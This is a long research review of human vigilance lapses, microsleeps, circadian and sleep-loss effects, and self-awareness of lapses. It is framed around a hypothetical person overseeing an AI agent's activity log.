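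In a May 2026 conference presentation, *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues argue that reluctance to report rare events contributes more than lapses to the decline in detection over time. They showed people a continuous stream of images, of which nine out of ten lasted 1.64 seconds and the rest lasted 2.04. Participants had to label every image "short" or "long", so the researchers could see when someone failed to respond. Over successive five-minute blocks, participants detected fewer long images and also mislabelled fewer short ones as long, which indicates growing reluctance to answer "long". Their ability to tell the two durations apart did not reliably change. Failures to respond became more common but did not account for the shift away from answering "long".

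This doesn't rule out lapses as a contributor, because a person can lapse and still respond. Someone whose mind has wandered might keep pressing "short" out of habit, which would be right nine times out of ten. Those presses would reduce both detections and false alarms, much as reluctance does, but they wouldn't be counted as missing responses.

| Study | Task | Lapses | Reluctance | Perception |
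|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarley and Yamani | Dots, 20 minutes | Increased | Increased | Worsened |
| Román-Caballero and colleagues | Arrows | Increased | Increased | No change |
| Gyles and colleagues (2023) | Dots, online | Increased | Increased | Unclear |
| *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* | Dots with visual noise | Increased | Increased | No change |
| Gyles and colleagues | Three-digit readings, 12 minutes | Increased | No change | Slightly better |
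| Skinner and colleagues | Length of images | More missing responses | Increased | No change |

The increase in lapses is the only result that appears in every row, although several of the studies share authors and methods. The size of the increase is much less certain. Gyles and colleagues note that in another experiment with digits, detection fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the next six. Signals in that experiment were at least ten times rarer than in their own task, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

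### Depleted, bored or no longer trying

According to resource depletion theory, attention is a store of energy that watching uses up. Rest should then replenish it, harder tasks should drain it faster, and perception should worsen as it runs low. According to mindlessness theory, lapses come from understimulation, because people doing something repetitive start responding automatically. A change of activity should then help even if it isn't restful, and a more demanding task should hold attention better.

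Resource-control theory holds that people's total attention stays constant, but that they gradually lose control over it or choose to direct it elsewhere, so more of it goes to their own thoughts. If so, harder tasks should suffer more from the same amount of mind wandering, because they leave less attention to spare. A related proposal is that the brain keeps weighing whether a task is still worth the effort. In that case, a break or anything else that makes the task seem worthwhile again should help.

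The evidence on breaks only partly fits the depletion theory. Mackworth found that a half-hour rest restored detection, as the theory predicts, but a telephone call during the watch, which isn't a rest, could also reduce the decline. In a 1958 experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection, and an exhausted resource seems unlikely to recover that fast. But in another 1958 experiment, a longer interruption sped up people's reactions more than a shorter one, which suggests that rest does more than break the monotony.

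Depletion and understimulation theories make opposite predictions about task difficulty, so varying it should be the best way to choose between them, but the results are inconsistent. In experiments from 1984, people watched for pairs of digits that differed by no more than one, and their detection fell over time. When the digits also had to add up to between 4 and 14, detection gradually rose. Other researchers then failed to reproduce this rise with complex tasks, and the 1995 analysis suggested that the rise occurs only under very particular conditions.

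Buckley and colleagues' results may help explain the inconsistency. Their harder task reduced microsleeps, as the understimulation theory predicts, but increased late answers, as the depletion theory predicts. The overall effect of difficulty may therefore depend on which kind of failure researchers count.

Resource-control theory has some direct support. In *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues describe evidence from a large military sample that performance declined as mind wandering increased over a 20-minute task. Luna, Tortajada and colleagues (2022) tested the theory's central claim in *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* and found that people's control over their attention declined alongside their vigilance. Neither result shows that one decline causes the other, because tiredness could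 produce both.

Reluctance to report a signal needs a partly separate explanation. People may start a watch expecting more signals than they get, and become more cautious as they learn how rare signals are. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* also describes an argument that motivation and effort are responsible, and that people demand more evidence to avoid mistakes.

Klein and Feltmate conclude that no single theory will explain the decrement and that each contains some truth. The depletion theory still looks weakest as a general account. It predicts that perception will worsen, but the newer experiments mostly don't find this, and it doesn't easily explain how quickly people recover. The theory that attention drifts away fits the steady increase in lapses better.

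### Whether trying harder helps

If people lapse partly because their effort fades, motivation should reduce lapses, but Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that no amount of motivation or training can make human vigilance perfect. They cite research by Sharpe and others in which lifeguards, including experienced ones, became worse within ten minutes at spotting drowning swimmers. They also point to fluctuations in brain networks and chemistry, and conclude that designers should stop relying on willpower.

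The claim is probably true, but it is weaker than it sounds. Some of the fluctuations that Sharpe and Tyndall cite happen several times a second, which is too fast to make Ines miss a line that stays on screen for eight seconds. Even if nobody can avoid every lapse, an employer still needs to know whether a motivated overseer has 40 lapses an hour or four.

*Investigating the role of attentional effort in the efficacy of goal-setting* (Strayer and Unsworth, 2025) suggests that motivation can make a difference, at least for half an hour. Eighty students took a reaction test in which a cross appeared above one of four lines and they pressed the matching key. Half had a vague goal, to respond as quickly as possible while staying at least 95 percent accurate. The others had the same accuracy goal and a target time, which tightened from 450 milliseconds to 400 and then 350 over the three blocks.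 All the students saw their reaction time after each correct answer.

Students with the vague goal slowed down slightly over the session, while those with targets sped up. A response counted as a lapse if it took more than twice the student's own average time. Lapses per student rose from 0.08 in the first block to 0.48 in the last with the vague goal, but fell from 0.18 to 0.10 with targets. Both groups reported being off task at just under a third of the thought probes in the first block. By the last block, this had risen to 59 percent with the vague goal and 41 percent with targets. The pupils of students with targets also widened more in response to the cross, a sign of greater effort.

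Students had very few lapses, however. Those with the vague goal averaged 0.65 over the whole session and those with targets 0.38, and this overall difference wasn't statistically significant. The stronger evidence comes from the slowest fifth of responses, which averaged 658 milliseconds with the vague goal and 528 with targets. That gap was partly because students with targets were faster in general, but a smaller difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Students with targets were also less accurate, at 96 percent compared with 98 percent for those with the vague goal.

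Strayer and Unsworth's results are consistent with Sharpe and Tyndall's. Students with targets still lapsed, and their minds still wandered more as time went on. But the experiment counts against the idea that effort is useless. The kind of encouragement seems to matter. Mackworth found that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, whereas telling them how they were doing reduced the decrement. More recently, *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* supports his finding on feedback. Over an 18-minute watch, measured sensitivity fell by 1.09 standardised units without feedback and by 0.40 with it.

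Overseers would be hard to motivate this way. Strayer and Unsworth's students saw a new cross every few seconds and learned immediately how they had done. Ines doesn't respond to most lines, so her employer usually has no response to time, and she may not learn until five o'clock that she missed the upload. A speed target could do harm if it led her to approve batches faster, since the students with targets made about twice as many errors.

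### Watches that last for hours

Lapses are very unlikely to keep increasing all afternoon at the rate measured in a short experiment, because in two-hour watches detection falls fast at first and then levels off. In the task with three-digit readings, the proportion of lapses rose by two percentage points in about eight minutes, measured from the middle of the first block to the middle of the last. If that rate continued, Ines would be inattentive for nearly two-thirds of log lines by five o'clock.

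Longer watches also provide evidence against a continuous decline. In the 1960s, the psychologist Jack Adams and his colleagues had people monitor complex displays for several hours. A signal might appear at any moment in any of six to 36 places. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that detection declined little or not at all, but that people missed a fair number of signals throughout. The complexity may have kept them interested, or searching so many places may have been hard enough that they performed poorly from the start and had less room to get worse. Or lapses may have increased but practice made up for them, as may have happened with the three-digit readings.

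More complexity doesn't reliably prevent a decline, though. In another experiment, people watching three displays at once began to miss more signals almost immediately.

A steady detection rate over an afternoon is therefore weak evidence that an overseer is attending well. If Ines's employer compared her results at two and four o'clock, they might find no difference and conclude that four hours is a reasonable watch, even though she had been missing events at the same rate since half past one.

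Several features of an agent's log would probably make lapses worse than in Mackworth's test. When harmless events come quickly, people detect fewer signals and their detection rate falls more steeply. They also do worse when events come at irregular intervals, apparently because they can't rest briefly between events. A log can be both fast and irregular. Ines may also see only one dangerous action in a week, while signals in the laboratory experiments came about every two minutes.

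Ines's approval requests might help her, because every twenty minutes or so they interrupt the watching and give her something different to do. A telephone call could reduce the decline in performance in Mackworth's test, and if these requests have the same effect, her afternoon would be more like a dozen short watches than one long one. But the decline can be well under way in 15 minutes, so she would still spend part of each interval watching after her performance has started to drop.

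Microsleeps may follow a different pattern over time. The lapses in Peiris and colleagues' steering task, most of them sleep-related, became less frequent after the middle of the hour, whereas detection in Mackworth's test kept declining. The timing of the steering lapses probably depended on both how sleepy the men were and how long they had been steering.

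## How time of day and lost sleep change the number of lapses

Ines starts her watch at one in the afternoon, about the same hour that the men in Peiris and colleagues' steering study were tested. Her employer could reduce her lapses by moving the watch to the morning if people lapse more in the afternoon, but this would help much less if lapses depend mostly on how long she has been awake and how well she slept.

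### The body clock and the pressure to sleep

The standard account of sleepiness, which the sleep researcher Alexander Borbély proposed in 1982, combines two processes. One of these, sleep pressure, builds while a person is awake and falls while they sleep. One likely cause is adenosine, a by-product of the brain's energy use that builds up during the day and inhibits the circuits that keep people awake. *The two‐process model of sleep regulation* (Borbély, 2022) describes experiments showing that the slow waves of deep sleep, which are stronger after sleep loss, decline exponentially over the night. The first hours of sleep therefore relieve more pressure than the last.

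The body clock is a small region of the brain that runs on a cycle of about 24 hours, whether or not the person has slept. Daylight keeps it synchronized with the outside world. The review *Postoperative cognitive dysfunction* explains that the clock's waking signal grows stronger through the day, peaks shortly before bedtime and disappears at night.

During the day, the two processes largely offset each other. Ines's sleep pressure is higher at five o'clock than at one, but so is the waking signal that opposes it. If sleep pressure rose faster than the waking signal for a few hours, that would explain an afternoon dip in alertness. At night, the waking signal fades just as sleep pressure is at its highest, so alertness falls steeply. *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews 40 years of experiments and lists some results that contradict the model,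 but the model remains the main framework in the field.

### Four drives in one day

*Simulator performance, microsleep episodes, and subjective sleepiness* (2006) provides the clearest evidence that microsleeps increase in the afternoon. Thirty-one healthy adults drove a simulator for half an hour at 10:00, 12:00, 14:00 and 16:00 while researchers recorded their brain activity. Microsleeps, reaction times, speed and lane-keeping all varied significantly over the day, and the risk of impairment was highest in the afternoon. Microsleeps correlated strongly with the risk of crashing (0.75). The drivers' ratings of their own sleepiness and alertness did not vary significantly.

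In *Simulator Performance vs. Neurophysiologic Monitoring*, Moller, Kayumov and colleagues give more detail about what was probably almost the same group. They tested 30 healthy adults in Toronto, aged 31 on average, on the same schedule, and screened out people with significant medical, psychiatric or sleep disorders. *Microsleep Episodes, Attention Lapses and Circadian Variation in Psychomotor Performance*, by Moller, Kayumov and Shapiro, describes a pilot with 16 people. They recruited through newspapers and hospital notice boards, and accepted only people who usually slept at least six and a half hours, went to bed between ten and midnight, and got up between seven and nine. If the later studies used similar rules, their participants slept better and more regularly than people in most workforces.

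The researchers designed the drive to make people drowsy. The road was a monotonous highway with few turns and no traffic lights, and drivers had to steer against occasional gusts of wind. They could read or watch television between drives, but not nap or drink coffee. The 30 healthy drivers averaged:

| Start of drive | Microsleeps per drive | Crashes per drive | Reaction to gusts (seconds) | Sleepiness rating before the drive (0 to 10) |
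|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 2.7 |
| 12:00 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.05 | 2.2 |
| 14:00 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.09 | 2.5 |
| 16:00 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.04 | 2.6 |

Microsleeps rose only from about one an hour in the morning to just over two in the late afternoon. The men in the steering study had 15 definite microsleeps per hour, but that count included microsleeps as short as one second, while the Toronto researchers counted only those of three seconds or more. Crashes showed no clear pattern over the day.

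The time of day may not have caused the increase. Everyone did the drives in the same order, so the 16:00 drive was also their fourth on the same dull road. The pilot had the same weakness, and Moller and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue with the task could have contributed to its results. To separate the effect of time of day from that of repetition, some people would have to take their first drive at 16:00.

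The pilot also found that only long microsleeps, of 15 to 30 seconds, increased, and they were most common at 16:00. Sleep-like episodes of three to 15 seconds did not vary significantly. The long ones matter more for Ines because a 15-second microsleep could easily cover all eight seconds that the web address is on her screen.

Drivers rated their sleepiness just before each drive, after more than an hour away from the simulator. The steady ratings show that drivers didn't feel sleepier before the afternoon drives, but not whether they noticed getting sleepy at the wheel.

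### Why other studies found no afternoon peak

Riley, Esterman and colleagues (2017), in *Time-of-day variation in sustained attentional control*, collected results from 6,363 volunteers aged 18 to 45 who took a four-minute online test. Photographs of cities and mountains faded into one another every 0.8 seconds. Volunteers had to press a key for each city but not for mountains, which made up one photograph in ten. They did best between nine and eleven in the morning, when they wrongly pressed for about 21 percent of mountains. They got slowly worse until eleven at night and did worst between three and seven in the morning, when they wrongly pressed for about 26 percent.

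The researchers also looked for eight- or 12-hour cycles, which a separate afternoon dip might have produced, and found none. The share of cities that people failed to respond to, the result closest to a lapse, ranged from 1.7 to 2.6 percent and had no significant daily pattern.

In *Daily arousal variation has little effect on sustained attention performance* (2023), the researchers Bond, Machida and Johnson and two relatives took a five-minute test every hour from 7 a.m. to 7 p.m., and again two weeks later. They had to press a key for every digit except 3. They felt sleepiest early and late in the day and most alert at around 2 p.m., when a dip might have been expected. When they felt sleepier, their reaction times were more erratic, but they made more wrong presses on only one of the two days. In a second study, 161 people took a similar test once, and their performance was unrelated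 to how sleepy they felt.

Bond and colleagues conclude that normal changes in alertness during the day don't affect sustained attention, but they compared performance with sleepiness ratings rather than directly with the time of day. If people don't always feel the sleepiness that causes their lapses, as the Toronto ratings might suggest, their performance could vary over the day without matching their ratings. So the study is only indirect evidence against an afternoon effect.

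Des Champs de Boishebert, Pradat and colleagues (2021), in *Microsleep versus Sleep Onset Latency during Maintenance Wakefulness Tests*, analysed microsleeps in 98 patients who took a clinical test at about 9:00, 11:00, 13:00 and 15:00. Each time, the patients tried to stay awake for 40 minutes with nothing to do. Most were receiving treatment for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. Sixty-one had at least one microsleep. The share who had a microsleep or fell asleep was highest at 13:00, but the differences between the four times weren't statistically significant.

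Task length probably explains much of the disagreement. People have little time to nod off during four or five minutes of constant key-pressing, and the first microsleeps in the steering study usually took much longer to appear. Pressing the key by mistake when a mountain appears is also a different kind of failure from a microsleep, and Buckley and colleagues found that people prone to late answers weren't especially prone to microsleeps.

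The clinical tests were longer than the Toronto drives, so task length can't explain the clinical result. A sleep disorder may keep people so sleepy all day that the hour makes little difference. Moller and colleagues also tested 27 patients with excessive daytime sleepiness, who averaged about three microsleeps per drive and had no more in the afternoon than in the morning. Motivation may also have mattered, since most patients in the clinical tests needed a good result to return to professional driving.

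Differences in chronotype, a person's natural tendency towards early or late hours, could also hide a dip. The Toronto pilot accepted only people with similar bedtimes, so their dips would probably have come at similar times. If early risers dip at one o'clock and late risers at five, averaging thousands of people could turn those dips into a gentle slope. Riley and colleagues did not measure chronotype, and each volunteer chose when to take the test, so the morning and evening groups may have had different mixes of chronotypes. Chronotype is a poor explanation for Bond and colleagues' results, because nearly all their participants were intermediate types.

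Healthy people probably have more microsleeps in the afternoon during long, dull tasks, but the increase is modest and the evidence for it is weak. The steering study found high counts but had no morning sessions for comparison, so it doesn't make the evidence stronger. On its own, this gives Ines's employer little reason to move her watch to the morning.

### Separating the time of day from hours awake

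On an ordinary day, someone tested at 4 p.m. has been awake six hours longer than they had at 10 a.m., so a difference in lapses could come from the time of day or the time awake. Researchers can separate the two effects with forced desynchrony, in which people live on artificial days too long or too short for the body clock to follow.

Zitting, Münch and colleagues (2018), in *Young adults are more vulnerable to chronic sleep deficiency*, kept 12 people aged 18 to 27 and 12 aged 55 to 70 in dimly lit private rooms with no clues to the time. For three weeks, each "day" lasted 28 hours, with about 21 and a half hours awake and six and a half in bed. The participants' body clocks kept to a cycle of roughly 24 hours, so they woke about four hours later in that cycle each "day" and were back near their starting point after a week. This let the researchers compare people who had been awake equally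 long at different points in the cycle, or awake for different lengths of time at the same point. Participants took a ten-minute PVT every four hours while awake.

Participants had more PVT lapses the longer they had been awake, and more with each week of short sleep. Lapses were most common two to six hours after body temperature reached its daily minimum, and least common about 14 to 18 hours after it. For someone whose temperature is lowest at 4 a.m., the worst period would be 6 to 10 a.m. and the best would be 6 to 10 p.m.

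This seems to contradict Riley and colleagues, whose volunteers did best between nine and eleven in the morning. But most of those volunteers had presumably just slept, so their low sleep pressure would have made up for a weak waking signal. A person who has been up all night does not have that low sleep pressure at nine in the morning. Riley and colleagues also describe a smaller forced-desynchrony experiment by Harrison and colleagues, with 18 people and a task much like Bond and colleagues'. Wrong presses increased with hours awake and, for any given number of hours awake, were most common in the middle of the body's night.

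Neither experiment settles whether there is an afternoon dip. Zitting and colleagues grouped their results into periods of about four hours, which could hide a short dip. Their participants also had the equivalent of only 5.6 hours in bed per 24 hours, so the size of the effects may not apply to rested people.

### One short night

Most people lose sleep less severely than in a three-week experiment, for example by going to bed too late before work. *Efficient and Regular Patterns of Nighttime Sleep are Related to Increased Vulnerability* (Innes, Poudel and Jones, 2013) tested 16 healthy adults aged 20 to 37 after a normal night and after a night with four hours in bed, a week apart. Half had the short night first. Each session began at 13:30 or 14:30, just after a lunch of hot noodles, and included 20 minutes of following a moving disc with a joystick while lying in a brain scanner. The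 researchers counted a microsleep when the person stopped moving the joystick for 0.5 to 15 seconds while looking drowsy and their eyes closed.

The participants slept 8.0 hours before one session and 3.5 before the other. The short night raised the average number of microsleeps in 20 minutes from 11.4 to 27.9, or from 34 to 84 per hour. The individual results imply that the share of time spent in microsleeps rose from 3.3 to 7.2 percent. Even when rested, the participants had far more microsleeps than the four per hour in Buckley and colleagues' joystick task, perhaps because they were lying down.

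Individuals again differed widely from the average. When rested, half of the participants had no microsleeps, and three people had 160 of the group's 183. After the short night, 15 of the 16 had at least one, and the median rose from 0.5 to 17. One person went from seven to 100, but the three with the most microsleeps when rested had slightly or considerably fewer. The number a person had when rested did not reliably predict the number they had when short of sleep, so an employer could not reliably use overseers' microsleeps on a normal afternoon to identify who would be most at risk after a bad night.

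A quick test before the shift wouldn't have identified them either. Everyone took a ten-minute PVT just before the joystick task, and the number of lapses on it barely correlated with the number of microsleeps that followed (0.19 when rested and 0.03 after the short night). The person who had 100 microsleeps had two PVT lapses beforehand, and another who had 60 had none.

Sixteen people are too few to rule out a modest link, and nobody had more than three PVT lapses, which left little variation to compare. Innes and colleagues also note that participants took the PVT first, sitting up, when they were probably at their most alert, though an employer would also use such a test at that point. The short night almost doubled the average number of PVT lapses, from 0.7 to 1.3, so the test detected the effect of lost sleep on the group but did not identify the people who would nod off.

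After the short night, microsleeps were more common in people who normally fell asleep quickly, slept soundly and kept regular hours, although the researchers had expected poor sleepers to have the most. One possible explanation is that some people keep regular hours because they suffer when they don't. The finding needs to be replicated, because the researchers tested many aspects of sleep in a small group and could have found some links by chance.

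### Night shifts

Suppose Ines's colleague Tomas gets up at seven in the morning and works his first night shift from eleven that night until seven. He starts after 16 hours awake and finishes after 24. Francis-Pester and colleagues' 26-hour experiment covers the same period. Almost all of its microsleeps came after the first 16 hours, when each person took five ten-minute PVTs. People had about 16 microsleeps per hour of testing in this period, roughly a hundred times the rate in the first 16 hours.

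This average is probably the best available guide to Tomas's first night. It could be too low, since he would watch for much longer at a stretch than the participants, who had nearly two hours between tests. But he could also turn on bright lights, drink coffee or nap before work, which could make the average too high for him. The average also depends heavily on a few vulnerable people, as it does in rested groups.

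An overseer who regularly works nights and sleeps during the day would start with less sleep pressure than Tomas. But unless their body clock had adjusted to that schedule, they would still be working without the signal it sends to keep them awake. If their body temperature reached its minimum at 4 a.m., the period when Zitting and colleagues found most PVT lapses would begin at 6 a.m., an hour before the end of the shift, and continue through the journey home.

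Researchers have tested shift workers at about that time but did not count lapses. *Subjective sleepiness, simulated driving performance and blink duration* (2006) measured how blink length and drifting within the lane changed with sleepiness in ten shift workers, who drove a simulator from eight to ten in the morning, once after a normal night's sleep and once after a night shift. In *Driver impairment at night and its relation to physiological sleepiness*, drivers were more likely to leave their lane once a physiological measure of sleepiness passed a certain level. Leaving the lane is more like missing a log line than a long blink is, but a driver can also drift out of the lane while fully awake.

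People also do worse at night on short attention tests. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment by Manly and colleagues in which ten students took a nine-minute version of the digit test every six hours for four days. The students made the most wrong presses at 1 a.m., the next most at 7 a.m., and fewer at 1 p.m. and 7 p.m. Unlike the possible afternoon dip, the night effect therefore doesn't depend on a long or especially dull task.

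Young people seem to cope worse with nights than older people. In Zitting and colleagues' experiment, the younger group had more PVT lapses than the older group in all three weeks, even though both groups felt about equally sleepy. *Wakefulness in young and elderly subjects driving at night* similarly reports that young drivers were sleepier in a simulator at night, and suggests that older drivers may have made more effort to resist sleep. Giving the night watch to the youngest overseers because they seem better able to handle it may therefore be a mistake. But the older volunteers in Zitting and colleagues' experiment had passed extensive medical screening, so they may have coped better than typical workers their age.

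## Whether people notice their own lapses

People notice some of their own lapses. If Ines noticed every lapse as it ended, she could make up for it by scrolling back to read the lines she had missed. Researchers have asked several different questions about whether people notice their lapses, and the answers don't always agree.

Researchers might ask whether a person notices a lapse at the time, remembers it later, knows how many lapses they had, or knows that they missed something. Suppose Ines is monitoring an AI agent, and at 3:20 her eyes close for ten seconds just as a web address appears on her screen. Her head jerks up and she knows at once that she nodded off, but the address left the screen two seconds ago and the lines she can see look normal, so she doesn't know that she missed anything. At five o'clock her manager asks whether she dozed off that afternoon, and she says once or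 twice, although a camera on her desk recorded 14 microsleeps.

People can also learn that they missed an event without remembering any lapse. Ines might find the upload during her five o'clock audit, remember that she was at her desk at twenty past three, and work out that she can't have been paying attention.

The upload takes twenty seconds, so Ines could stop it only if she noticed her lapse at the time. If she scrolls back the moment she wakes, she has up to ten seconds to find the address, understand it and stop the agent. Remembering the lapse at five o'clock could still help her find a persistent event, such as the swapped dates.

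### One question after an hour of steering

The steering study is good evidence that people aren't completely unaware of their lapses. At the end of each session, Peiris and colleagues asked each man whether he was aware of any lapses or periods of sleep. All but one of the 14 men who had lapsed said they had. Four men also reported lapsing in a session in which the researchers had found no lapses.

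This doesn't show that the men noticed each lapse. They answered one question about a whole hour, so a man could correctly say yes whether he had lapsed once or 140 times. He could also say yes without having noticed any particular lapse, because after an hour of dull steering in a warm, dim room he might reasonably assume that his attention had failed at some point, especially when a researcher asked about it.

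Sessions without lapses are the best check on whether people notice their own lapses, because someone who always reports a lapse will be wrong about those sessions. Four men wrongly reported lapses, but Peiris and colleagues don't say how many sessions were free of them. Four mistakes in five such sessions would make the answers nearly worthless, while four in 15 would make them fairly informative.

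The four men may have been right. Peiris and colleagues suggest that some people overestimate their lapses, but also that these men may have had lapses of attention while awake. The study was poor at detecting those, because an arrow that drifted off target without stopping didn't count as a lapse.

The men also had a cue that Ines lacks. After a few seconds' sleep, a man would often have found his arrow in the wrong place, but Ines's log looks much the same after a lapse as it did before.

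### Catching a wandering mind

Psychologists can more directly study what people notice while awake by asking them to press a key whenever they realise their mind has wandered, and also interrupting them with thought probes, which ask whether it has. Episodes that people report unprompted are called "self-caught", and those revealed only by a probe are "probe-caught". If people always noticed straight away that their mind had wandered, there would be no probe-caught episodes.

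Schooler, Reichle and Halpern used this method with readers in 2004. The readers caught themselves zoning out about 5.4 times in 45 minutes, according to a passage quoted in *How Much Do You ‘Zone Out’ While Reading?*, and the probes detected further episodes they hadn't reported. The researchers concluded that people are often unaware of zoning out, at least at first.

In *Intentionality and meta-awareness of mind wandering*, Seli, Ralph and colleagues (2017) used the method in a task more like a vigilance test. Students pressed a key in time with 900 tones, one every 1.3 seconds, and another key whenever they noticed their minds wandering. Eighteen probes interrupted them over about 20 minutes. The students caught themselves about five times on average, but reported mind wandering at 41 percent of the probes. More than a third never caught themselves.

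The two counts can't be compared directly, because the number of probe-caught episodes depends on how many probes the researchers use. Forty-one percent of 18 probes is about seven episodes, so a direct comparison would suggest that the students noticed five episodes out of 12. With twice as many probes, the researchers would have caught roughly twice as many episodes, even if the students were just as good at noticing.

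A probe also doesn't show whether the person was about to notice. The students' averages would be about the same if each episode lasted 40 seconds and ended either when the student noticed it or when a probe interrupted. In that case, no episode would have ended unnoticed, and the students would just have been slow to notice. This can't be the whole explanation, because the students who never caught themselves were presumably not free of mind wandering. But the 41 percent is better read as the share of time students spent off task without having reported it yet, not the share of episodes they never noticed.

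Even an overseer who notices her own lapses may notice them too late. If Ines took 40 seconds to realise that she was thinking about her sister, the upload could begin and end in that time.

### Why the wording of the question matters

In another experiment that Seli and colleagues analysed, 80 students did the same task but didn't have to catch themselves. At each probe they said whether they had been on task, mind wandering and aware of it, or mind wandering and unaware of it. They reported mind wandering at 64 percent of probes, and they said they had been aware of it more often than not. The self-catching method would have counted all of these episodes as unnoticed.

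Both methods probably distort the answer. Asking people directly at a probe may overstate awareness, because the probe makes them think about their attention, and once they realise that their minds had wandered, they may believe they knew it all along. The self-catching method probably understates awareness, because people may know that their minds are wandering and not press the key. Students in Seli and colleagues' experiment had a reason not to press it, since doing so brought up another question. At 12 percent of the probes, students said they had let their minds wander on purpose. Seli and colleagues think that these students started deliberately and then lost track of what they were doing, but some of them may have known throughout that their minds were wandering.

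People may also hide mind wandering to look good. *Catching the wandering mind with real-time triggers* (Shelat, Schooler and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes an experiment in which 58 people did a monotonous task with a key press on every trial. When someone's last three responses were unusually fast or slow for them, the computer interrupted with either a memory test or a thought probe. After unusually fast responses, people remembered less of what they had just seen and were more likely to report mind wandering. But reports matched response times less well among people who had claimed many socially desirable traits in a questionnaire. That suggests some of them weren't being frank, although these people may also be worse at observing their own attention.

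If people hold back when reporting their lapses, they should report more accurately when they believe someone can check. Zedelius, Broadway and Schooler (2015), in *Motivating meta-awareness of mind wandering*, tested this with a fake eye tracker. Students read a simple story one word at a time, pressing one key when the text turned into gibberish and another when they caught their minds wandering. Some believed the device could detect mind wandering. Of these, one group was promised up to five dollars for accurate reports, and another was promised the money for both reporting accurately and catching themselves often.

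| Group | Students | Correlation between self-catches and missed gibberish |
|---|---|---|
| No eye tracker | 31 | 0.34 |
| Fake eye tracker | 23 | 0.72 |
| Fake eye tracker, pay for accuracy | 25 | 0.75 |
| Fake eye tracker, pay for accuracy and frequent self-catching | 23 | 0.53 |

Students who thought the researchers could check on them gave reports that correlated more closely with their performance, though paying for frequent reports seems to have reversed part of that improvement. These correlations are uncertain because the groups were small and students missed only one or two of the 28 gibberish passages on average. They also show only that students who caught themselves lapsing more often tended to miss more gibberish, not that they caught the same lapses that made them miss it. An overseer who reports many lapses may therefore lapse more often, rather than be especially good at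 noticing lapses.

Paying students for accuracy also increased self-catches by about five per student compared with the group that had no eye tracker, though the plausible range runs from almost zero to ten. The researchers had expected the largest increase in the group paid for frequent catches, but their planned test did not support that prediction. The result still suggests that people can notice more mind wandering when they have a reason to try.

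Noticing more of their lapses didn't help the students detect more gibberish. Zedelius and colleagues point out that the students couldn't go back to earlier words, so they couldn't repair a lapse after noticing it. Ines can scroll back, which makes noticing more useful to her, but she has to do it soon enough.

Some conditions appear to increase mind wandering and make it harder to notice. In *Lost in the Sauce* (2009), Sayette, Reichle and Schooler gave 54 men either alcohol or a placebo before a reading task. The men who drank alcohol were more likely to be zoning out when probed, and Zedelius and colleagues report that they also caught themselves less often. A craving for cigarettes had the same two effects in a later study. Tiredness might too, but these experiments didn't test it.

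### Feeling sleepy before performance falls

Lapses caused by drowsiness may be easier to anticipate, because sleepiness builds over minutes or hours. Manousakis, Mann and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of sleepiness*, kept 18 healthy young adults awake for 40 hours. Every two hours, participants rated their sleepiness on the Karolinska scale and took a psychomotor vigilance test (PVT). Their ratings rose three hours before their performance got worse, and four to six hours before the researchers saw physical signs of drowsiness, such as microsleeps.

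Within individuals, higher sleepiness ratings went with more PVT lapses (correlation 0.75), but the correlation between individuals was weaker. Ines might therefore learn that a 7 is a bad sign for her, but her employer couldn't conclude from it that she was in more danger than a colleague who gave a 5. The same problem appears in Zitting and colleagues' study, where the younger group had more lapses than the older group but felt no sleepier.

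The experiment's length probably raised the correlation. Sleepiness and lapses both increase a lot over 40 hours awake, so anyone who can tell an ordinary afternoon from the end of a sleepless night will produce a strong correlation. Ines needs to detect much smaller changes between one o'clock and five. The Toronto drivers' flat ratings before their afternoon drives suggest this is harder.

People also seem to get used to being short of sleep. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) restricted healthy adults to four or six hours in bed for 14 consecutive nights. Their PVT lapses kept increasing throughout, but their sleepiness ratings rose in the first few days and then changed little. An overseer who has slept six hours a night for weeks may honestly report feeling normal.

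### What tired drivers know

Driving studies provide the most realistic tests of whether people know they are too sleepy to perform well. In *Feeling sleepy?* (Anderson, Cai and colleagues, 2023), 16 night-shift workers drove a real car around a closed track for two hours, once after a night's sleep and once after a night at work. An observer in the passenger seat had a second brake. Every 15 minutes the drivers stopped and rated their sleepiness and eight symptoms, such as blurred vision and a wandering mind.

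Drivers reported warning signs before every near-crash, always rating their sleepiness at 7 or higher in the preceding 15 minutes. They also reported struggling to keep their eyes open before 90 percent of near-crashes, and mind wandering before the same percentage. A dropping head was a poor warning sign, reported before only 30 percent of near-crashes.

Drivers' ratings were much worse at predicting microsleeps than near-crashes. If we randomly pick one rating that a driver gave before a quarter-hour with a near-crash and another from before a quarter-hour without one, the first would be higher about 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. For microsleeps, even the useful ratings were right only 65 to 73 percent of the time.

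Drivers' ability to recognise a dangerous moment may be even lower than measured. Anderson and colleagues analysed both drives together, so a rating could appear accurate just because it differed between the drive after a night of work and the drive after sleep. Stopping every 15 minutes to answer questions may also have made the drivers more aware of how they felt.

Drivers in simulators also seem to notice when they are sleepy. In *Falling asleep whilst driving*, 28 young adults drove for two hours in the afternoon after a short night's sleep. They knew they were sleepy well before they had major incidents that indicate falling asleep, and they were typically fighting sleep by then.

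People notice their own sleepiness less reliably when they have nothing to do. In *Sleepiness is not always perceived before falling asleep in healthy, sleep-deprived subjects* (Herrmann et al., 2010), 28 students went a night without sleep and then sat through four 40-minute trials, with instructions to stay awake as long as possible and signal as soon as they felt sleepy. Seventeen fell asleep, at least briefly, in one or more trials without signalling first. A reward for staying awake and signalling accurately made the men more reliable, but not the women, who had done better from the start.

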